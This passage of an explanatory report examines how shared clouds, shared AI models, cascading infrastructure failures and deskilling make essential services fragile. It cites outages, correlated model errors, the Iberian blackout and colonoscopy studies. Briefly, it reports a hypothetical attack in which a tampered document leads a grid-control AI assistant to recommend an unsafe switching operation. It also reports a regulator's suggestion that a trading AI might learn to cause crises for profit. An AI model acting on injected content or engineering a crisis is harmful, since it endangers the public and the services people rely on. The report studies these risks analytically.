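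Above the chips is the cloud, the computers that companies rent over the internet instead of owning. Al-Eqtisadiah's *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026), a newspaper report that uses figures from the consultancy Synergy, puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the European cloud market at about 70 percent. The three also account for 63 percent of worldwide investment in cloud infrastructure and 48 percent of data-centre capacity. These figures don't capture all of the risk, because each company divides its cloud into regions, and customers in the same region can lose power together. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, describes how a fault in an underground cable cut the main power to a Google data centre in London that October. The outage disrupted banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours. In March, drone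 strikes had damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Foundation models, which are large AI models that many companies adapt for their own products, run on the same few clouds, so this layer is somewhat less varied than it looks. It appears to be the most varied layer, and one public leaderboard hosts more than 2,000 models. When Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the AI search company Perplexity told its users that the failure had taken it down, according to Android Central's *Massive AWS outage took down the internet for several hours* (2025). Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

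Shared software is used across the other layers. The most damaging outage of recent years began in a program installed on fewer than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers.

### Three outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list that held only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the mistake crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a crashed machine could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. About 97 percent of the machines were running again six days later.

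Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million computers. These were a small share of the total, but a disproportionate number belonged to large organisations, and banks and airports came to a halt. Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud risk for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

The Amazon outage began shortly before midnight, Pacific time, on 19 October 2025, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause. DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services use, and computers find it through the internet's address system. One program plans which machines DynamoDB's address should point to, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, carry out those plans.

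That night one copy was running very slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the last one, but by the time it acted the check was out of date, and it replaced a recent plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans at that moment, deleted that plan and with it every address for the database. Amazon ran three copies so that the system would keep working if one failed, but the fault lay in how the copies interacted. Extra copies of a program protect against a broken machine but not against a bug in the program, because every copy has the same bug.

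Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but the system that starts new ones had lost its connections to its machines. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once and became overloaded, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering it. A backlog of network settings followed, and then automatic health checks began removing equipment that was working.

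CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, probably near the low end. The total loss must be larger, since companies don't insure everything and many may not claim for a short outage. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) reports more than 17 million user complaints about the outage, the most for any incident that year.

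Microsoft's outage on 12 and 13 November 2026 lasted even longer. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to three problems that were each harmless alone. A software change in July had left a hidden bug in the gateway, the group of servers that receive traffic for email and other services. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of use for another reason. Then, 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's Teams chat service moved to this gateway from a second one, adding to its load.

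Microsoft keeps two gateways of different design so that services can move from one to the other. This is sensible engineering, but the move to the backup helped cause the failure. Two systems that back each other up are not independent, because trouble in one sends traffic to the other. As servers froze, automatic controls sent their traffic to the healthy ones, which then froze too, until more than 80 percent had stopped responding. A separate fault kept the barriers between regions from containing the damage. Testing had missed the bug partly because the laboratory machines were weaker than those in service.

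| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Amazon, October 2025 | Microsoft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Security software on Windows computers | Addresses of a database in one region | Gateway servers for email and other services |
| Duration | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair computers | About 14.5 hours | About 24 hours |
| Reach | 8.5 million computers | Nearly 70,000 organisations | Problems in 74 countries and territories within about an hour |
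| Cost | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | $38 million to $581 million for insurers | No total estimate |

*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) gives the count of countries. It is hard to say whether Microsoft's outage was larger than Amazon's, because the figures for reach measure different things. Haranas quotes the head of a Microsoft partner company describing the cost as "millions and millions of dollars", but that could describe almost any large outage.

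None of the three incidents was a failure of an AI model. They are direct evidence of how AI services can go down, since those services run on the same clouds and software, but they are evidence about shared errors only by analogy. The ten-services arithmetic also leaves out the longer repair time when services fail together, which the Amazon and Microsoft accounts both describe. Microsoft's servers came back and froze again under a queue of waiting traffic that a service failing alone would not have faced, and Amazon's had jammed in a similar way while they tried to reconnect.

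### When different models make the same mistake

An error shared by many services is harder to notice than an outage, and can occur even when every supplier is working normally. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan introduced the standard model of this idea in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms hire in turn from the same candidates. Each firm ranks them using either its own human evaluator, who makes independent mistakes, or an algorithm available to both firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a shared algorithm can make everyone worse off even when it is more accurate than the human evaluators, as *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) summarises.

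A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Three candidates are worth 10, 4 and 1 to whoever hires them. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 60 percent of the time and otherwise at random, while the algorithm is correct 67 percent of the time. Each firm is equally likely to choose first. A firm's expected gain is then:

| | The other firm uses a human | The other firm uses the algorithm |
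|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses a human** | 6.38 | 6.26 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 6.63 | 6.34 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it and get 6.34 each, though they would each have got 6.38 with humans. The loss comes from the second hire. If the first firm wrongly passes over the best candidate, a second human will often catch the mistake, but a second copy of the algorithm will repeat it. The algorithm would have to be right about 69 percent of the time for the two firms together to do as well as they would with humans who are right 60 percent of the time.

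In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested whether AI systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Their measure of this, outcome homogenisation, divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10 percent of people, both would fail the same person 1 percent of the time by chance, so an actual rate of 4 percent gives a score of 4. Systems that shared training data reliably scored higher. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

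Modern language models share a lot of training text, and they tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Newer results in narrower fields are higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 568 questions. The correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

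Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models fail together, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each mistake was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs still failed together more often than chance, but the excess was modest, at about 17 percent of the possible maximum for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 9 percent for the least similar. The correction matters to a hospital that wants to know how much it would gain from a different second model. But if every hospital's model gives the same wrong diagnosis, the harm to patients is the same whether the cause is shared training data or a hard case.

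Buying from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other, but the errors of accurate models were more alike even when their makers and designs differed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulated AI traders in financial markets, likewise found that the errors of two strong models from different companies were more alike than those of two weak models from one company. Models sold by different companies can also be near-duplicates. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

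Measuring how often pairs of models fail together is also not enough to show how often every model fails at once, which is the worst case. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are statistically independent. The results for each pair would be the same whether all three models are wrong together an eighth of the time (as with three coin flips), a quarter of the time (if the number of wrong models is always odd), or never (if that number is always even).

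*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers to measure the worst case, in which every model fails the same problem. All 67 failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to pairs of models predicted about 2 percent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by all 67 models, so even a few mistakes would change the result.

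Voting among models does not correct an error that most of them share. On the Colombian questions, 15 models scored 84 percent by majority vote, below the best single model's 91 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98 percent of the questions.

### The case for monoculture

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics of monoculture went too far (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They address the common fear that a person rejected by one algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without work however many algorithms the firms use, though monoculture changes which ten. They also think that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from one algorithm.

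Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when the firms picked language models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) if the rankings were independent. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most people only benefit from an interview if it leads to a job, and the number of jobs has not changed. Total exclusion may also be uncommon in general. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites research by Gorecki and Hardt that found systematic exclusion without recourse to be rare.

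The argument about jobs does not apply to most serious AI failures, because one person's loss does not benefit anyone else. When every triage model misses the same sign of sepsis, no other patient is saved as a result. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would be hired when firms used a variety of algorithms. Triage alarms, fraud checks and safety inspections are much more like this case than like a competition for a fixed number of jobs.

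The point about correction does apply here. One repair to a shared model reaches all 200 hospitals, just as one fault does. The benefit depends on how quickly the repair is made. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, which was fast by most standards but too slow to prevent widespread outages.

### Are large suppliers safer?

There is a strong case that large suppliers are more reliable. A company like Amazon can afford specialist engineers, spare data centres and security guards, while a small clinic may keep its server in a cupboard and have only one person who knows the password. In the ten-services example, if services that ran their own computers would each be down 1 percent of the time, a shared supplier breaks even if it is down 0.109 percent of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year. The Amazon outage alone exceeded that yearly limit, and the Microsoft outage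 was two and a half times the limit.

But suppose the clinics are worse at running computers than that, and each would be down 5 percent of the time. The expected harm with ten separate suppliers rises to 0.725, and the shared supplier can be down for 64 hours a year before it does more harm. Amazon and Microsoft would then do less harm than the separate suppliers, even in a bad year. So the result depends mostly on how unreliable the alternatives are, and good figures for that are scarce because a clinic's broken server rarely makes the news. The comparison also assumes that a supplier is either completely up or completely down. During the Amazon outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, so relying on one supplier doesn't have to create a single point of failure.

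The effect on security is harder to judge. A large supplier probably fixes known weaknesses sooner than a clinic would, but an attacker who can choose a target has more to gain from breaking into the supplier.

Even a clearly more reliable supplier can leave society worse off when many services share it. Suppose ten services would each be down on 1 percent of days, independently of one another, if they stayed separate, while a shared supplier is down on 0.3 percent of days. Switching cuts each service's downtime by 70 percent, so its managers have good reason to switch. But if harm grows with the square of the number of services down at once, expected daily harm rises from 0.109 to 0.3 once all ten have switched, almost three times as much. Managers can't see this increase in their own service's records because it comes entirely from other services being down on the same day.

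## How does an AI failure spread from one essential service to another?

When two services fail together, it can be hard to tell a cascade from a common-mode failure. One test is whether the second service would have kept working if somebody had protected the first. Suppose a faulty AI model at an electricity company cuts the power to a district, and the water pumps there stop. Protecting the grid would have kept the pumps running, so this is a cascade. If the water company ran its pumps with the same faulty model, they might have stopped even with the power on, and that would be a common-mode failure.

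A water company needs different defences against a power cut and a faulty AI model. A generator keeps the pumps going through a power cut, but it does not help if the model is wrong. For that, the company needs a second model or staff who can run the pumps by hand.

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) describes a third pattern, the escalating failure, in which a disruption in one service makes a separate problem in another worse or slower to fix. For example, a telephone outage delays the crew repairing a burst water main.

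### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi and colleagues also sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds, which researchers still use. The AI examples in the table apply their definitions.

| Kind | How one service depends on another | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | It uses something that the other produces or delivers | A data centre needs electricity and cooling water |
| Cyber | It needs information that arrives over a network | A grid operator's forecasting model needs readings from meters and weather stations |
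| Geographic | The two are so close that one local event can damage both | A flood reaches a data centre and the substation beside it |
| Logical | The link works in some other way, often through people's decisions | An AI system finds a flaw in common software, and hundreds of companies rush to install the correction in the same week |

The effects of a failure can reach well beyond the service where it starts. When the Galaxy 4 satellite failed in 1998, most pagers in the United States stopped working, including those of doctors on call. During California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, electricity cuts disrupted the pipelines that carried petrol and jet fuel.

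Unlike the other kinds, geographic dependence produces common-mode failures rather than cascades by the test above, because protecting the data centre from the flood would do nothing for the substation. Logical dependence is the hardest kind to map. An engineer can trace a physical connection such as a cable, but there is no record of which companies will react to the same piece of news.

### Why linked networks can collapse suddenly

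Dependence between services is more dangerous when it is mutual. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models a network of power stations and a network of computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs electricity from the station. A station or computer fails if its partner fails, or if damage cuts it off from the main connected part of its own network.

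If some of the stations are destroyed at random, their computers stop. Losing those computers cuts off other computers, whose stations then stop too, and this cuts off still more stations. The damage passes back and forth between stations and computers until nothing else fails.

Suppose the links within each network are random and each node (a station or a computer) has k of them on average. The smallest share of nodes that must survive the initial damage, if the system is to hold together, is then:

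One network alone: 1 ÷ k

Two networks that depend on each other: 2.4554 ÷ k

With four links per node, a network on its own holds together until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes. The linked pair collapses at 39 percent. The equations also give the share of stations still working once the failures stop:

| Stations destroyed at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two linked networks |
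|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the linked system is badly degraded but still running at 38 percent and fails completely at 39 percent. An operator who judged the safety margin by how well the system had coped with earlier damage would get no warning of the collapse.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected hubs, which help a single network survive random damage, make linked networks more likely to collapse for the same average number of links. This is partly because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected partner in another. A huge data centre at the end of a single power line has roughly this problem.

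The model leaves out most of what engineers do to prevent cascades. It has no batteries, repair crews or manual controls, and a station that loses its computer fails at once. A follow-up with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks that only partly depend on each other, which is more realistic. The collapse can then be gradual. If random damage strikes both networks and nodes have four links on average, the collapse is gradual when fewer than half of the nodes in each network depend on a node in the other.

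The *Nature* article cited Italy's 2003 blackout as a real example, but the official inquiry traced that blackout mainly to overloaded power lines from Switzerland. So the model shows that sudden collapse is possible but is weak evidence about how often real infrastructure fails this way.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a similar concern, without equations, in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by their complexity and by how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are.

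His main case was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water when the reactor needed it.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add new ways for parts to interact. The payroll software company Workday had a failure of this kind on 13 November 2026. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, services at its backup site for disaster recovery unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and damaged the live system.

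Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but not especially complex, because engineers understood how the parts fitted together. AI could make them more complex. If one model forecasts demand, another buys electricity and a third schedules repairs, the three can affect one another in ways that their separate suppliers never tested.

Critics point out that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet have run for decades with few serious accidents. Perrow could reply that some accidents still happened, but a prediction that an accident will happen sooner or later can never be proved wrong. He also had no way to measure complexity independently of the accidents it was supposed to explain. His theory is more useful as practical advice to give operators more time to respond when a system can't be made simple.

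### AI on both sides of the loop

AI and infrastructure already depend on each other. AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of US critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe how AI is in turn becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to intervene when something goes wrong. They compare the growing reliance on AI with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and think the stakes are higher now.

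A power grid that uses AI and the data centre that runs the AI can depend on each other, but a failure in one may not travel all the way round the loop. For a power cut to do so, it has to hit the data centre, the data centre's generators have to fail, and the grid has to depend on the AI so heavily that losing it causes further outages. Suppose a power failure disables the grid's AI one time in ten, and losing the AI causes another power failure one time in ten. Then one power failure in a hundred would complete the loop.

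More generally, let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, the expected total from a single failure is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

If R is the average number of further failures that each failure causes, one initial failure leads to two in total when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. At 1 or above, the cascade can keep growing until no services are left to fail. An extra dependence on AI that raised R by 0.05 would therefore increase the total from 2 to about 2.2 if R started at 0.5, but from 10 to 20 if it started at 0.9. Nobody has measured R for a modern economy, and it can't be worked out from a diagram of which services depend on which.

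The research on AI itself is thin. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure. They describe four ways in which failures could spread:

- AI adds software links between services that older maps of dependence leave out.
- Automated decisions pass a failure on faster than people can react.
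- Many operators share one model, so a single compromise reaches all of them.
- Protective AI systems react to one another and make a disturbance worse.

When a model shared by several services fails, that is a common-mode failure by the test at the start of this section, although the services it stops could then set off cascades.

Thapa and colleagues describe a plausible but hypothetical failure involving an AI assistant in a grid control room. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the false information. Only 23 of the 226 sources in their review dealt with spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. The researchers call the evidence on spread sparse because such cascades are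 hard to observe, and they could not establish how often cascades happen or how large they would be.

### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is one of the best recent examples of how the loss of one service affects the rest, although AI did not cause it. The times of grid events come from the October 2025 factual report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators (*Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

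| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes, and operators calm them |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses the generators behind it |
| 12:33:16 | More generators begin to disconnect as the voltage rises |
| 12:33:21 | The main lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids have collapsed |
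| 12:44 | A line from France is live again, and the restart begins |
| 00:22 | Portugal finishes restoring its transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | Spain finishes restoring its own |

Generators switch off automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some of those that switched off had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected, until the grid collapsed.

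Other services failed at very different speeds. Electric trains stopped at once, and rescuers had to help about 35,000 passengers. Many phone masts kept working until their batteries ran out. The internet company Cloudflare measured an immediate drop in traffic of around 60 percent in Spain and 50 percent in Portugal. Within five hours, traffic was down around 80 percent in Spain and 90 percent in Portugal, partly because home routers had no power. Hospitals switched to generators and mostly kept going. News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including three members of one family killed by generator fumes.

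Thapa and colleagues contrast physical failures, which they say spread over hours, with AI failures, which could spread at machine speed. Spain's phone masts did fail over hours, but its grid went from the first large disconnection to total collapse in 27 seconds, too fast for any operator to intervene, and AI played no part. How quickly a failure spreads depends mostly on the backups between one service and the next. By analogy, an ambulance service that cannot dispatch without its AI system would stop at once, as the trains did, while one with a practised fallback could keep working, as the hospitals did.

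### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

A closer analogy to AI comes from finance, because automated decisions spread the trouble there. The timeline is based on *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund's program starts to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion |
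| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, turn from buying to selling, and the futures fall 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and the price drops another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses futures trading for five seconds, and the price starts to recover |
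| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many firms have stopped trading shares, and some shares sell for a cent while others sell for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to sensible levels |

The selling could speed up and spread without any malfunction. The fund's program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. When other programs passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fall spread from futures to shares because traders who bought the falling futures sold the matching shares to cover themselves.

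People still argue about the cause. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders made the fall worse but did not start it.

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, but financial authorities now have to consider systems that learn. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named four main weaknesses: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyber attacks, and poor models or data. Its follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that most authorities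 had only begun to monitor these weaknesses and lacked comparable data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) suggested that a trading system might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause one, though nobody has documented a case.

By late 2026, regulators had not settled whether their guidance for banks should cover AI agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies left them out that year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Failures in ordinary software were still affecting more than one bank at a time. On 16 November, a bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments for its own customers and for people at other banks who were sending them money.

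### Nine outages in six days

Hochstein lists nine prominent outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, including the JPMorgan bug. The others hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Workday, the AI company Anthropic, United Airlines, the National Security Agency (NSA), Apple and the hotel group Marriott. Many people thought the outages were a cascade.

One of the nine certainly involved a cascade. A communications network at the FAA became overloaded, apparently after technicians installed a new router in Arkansas. Several control centres had communication problems, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled over 18,000 flights from Friday to Sunday, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

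There is no good evidence that the FAA's or Microsoft's failure caused the others. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that officials said they had no sign of a link. The known causes also differ. Coincidence is more plausible than it sounds. If newsworthy outages happened independently at an average of three a week, there would be a week with nine or more about once every five years. Reporters also look harder for outages when outages are already in the news.

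A third explanation is that the organisations were all responding to the same pressure. In October, AI tools had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and organisations everywhere hurried to install fixes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* blames many of the outages on this work. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that the bank's head gives the same explanation for the banks' recent glitches. The evidence for individual outages is weaker, as Hochstein found explicit reports of such repairs only for the NSA. If this explanation is right, the outages are a national-scale example of the logical dependence that Rinaldi and colleagues describe, and AI would have helped to cause several of them in one week without any AI system failing.

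### When connection absorbs a shock

Connections also help keep services running. The lines from France disconnected during the Iberian collapse, but that afternoon they and a cable from Morocco helped restart Spain's grid.

Whether a failure spreads depends a lot on spare capacity. Imagine ten hospitals that each have 60 patients and 10 empty beds. If one closes, ambulances can move its 60 patients into the 90 empty beds at the other nine, which saves lives. If two close, 120 patients need beds and only 80 are empty, so the same transfers overwhelm the hospitals that were still working.

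The same pattern appears among banks. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that when banks are densely linked by debts, a small loss is spread thinly enough for each bank to bear its share, but a large enough shock spreads to all of them. A highly connected system can therefore absorb small failures for years and still be more dangerous than a less connected one when a large failure occurs.

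Time matters as much as capacity, because a failure spreads only if it lasts longer than the next service can manage without the one that failed. Phone masts with a few hours of battery power would have kept working through a one-hour blackout, but this one lasted most of a day in some places. Similarly, a 14-hour outage of an AI model does little harm to a hospital that can sort patients on paper for two days, but it is an emergency almost immediately for an ambulance service that can manage without the model for only ten minutes.

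## Can a society switch off an AI system that it depends on?

When an ambulance service first installs an AI model to rank calls, the service could probably last for weeks without the model, because its dispatchers have been ranking calls themselves. As its dependence grows, it may reach the point where it can last only ten minutes. A fallback needs people who know the work, enough of them to do it, written procedures that match the current equipment, and spare capacity for the backlog. All of this costs money every month but is useful only when the AI stops, so a manager who cuts it saves money at once and sees no harm while the AI is running.

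Suppose a city gets 50 emergency calls an hour, and ten dispatchers can each rank six an hour by hand. Then a model takes over the ranking, and the service keeps only four dispatchers to supervise it. If the model is switched off, those four can rank 24 calls an hour, so the queue grows by 26 calls an hour. If lack of practice has slowed them to four calls an hour each, they can rank only 16, which is 44 fewer than the original ten could. Retraining would restore eight of those 44, but the other 36 were lost because the service cut six jobs.

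Suppose the model starts to misjudge some heart attacks. If this happened in the model's first month of use, a supervisor with a vague suspicion could switch it off and lose almost nothing. Five years later, switching it off in the morning would leave hundreds of callers waiting by the evening, so she wants proof first, and the model keeps making mistakes while she looks for it.

### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

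Researchers call this deskilling. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines it as the decline of skills clinicians already had, because automation leaves them less independent practice. The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

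Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations from the three months before AI arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before AI arrived (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 on the later AI-free days (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

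However, AI may not have been the only thing that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they did not know the reason for the examination. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

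The fall was very uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by ordinary ones. That does not explain the fall in the average well, though, because the clinics were not chosen for their high starting rates. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are the most dangerous kind, stayed the same.

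The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study. A Norwegian trial from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a different measure from the Polish one, so the figures in the table are best compared within each row.

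| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better, and the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not fall over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this result as reassuring. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

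The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues think the lapse may be temporary. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk suspected that his colleagues had come to rely on AI too much, and attention probably recovers faster than skill. Even a temporary lapse matters in a shutdown, because patients need good care from the first day. Neither study covers doctors who have relied on AI for ten years, or who never learned to work without it.

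### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Their experience is only an analogy, because an autopilot follows fixed rules and does a narrower job than a modern AI system.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the crew never worked out what was wrong. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the plane hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators noted that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Like this autopilot, automation typically handles routine conditions and returns control to people in an emergency, when the task is hardest.

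In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration saw more handling errors in flight data and encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often. A year later, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and noticing that an instrument had failed.

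If the same is true of AI, a quick test of a fallback could be misleading. Dispatchers might still take calls and send ambulances smoothly, yet be slow to notice that two calls describe the same motorway crash. AI also takes over much more of the thinking than an autopilot does, so the loss of skill could be larger.

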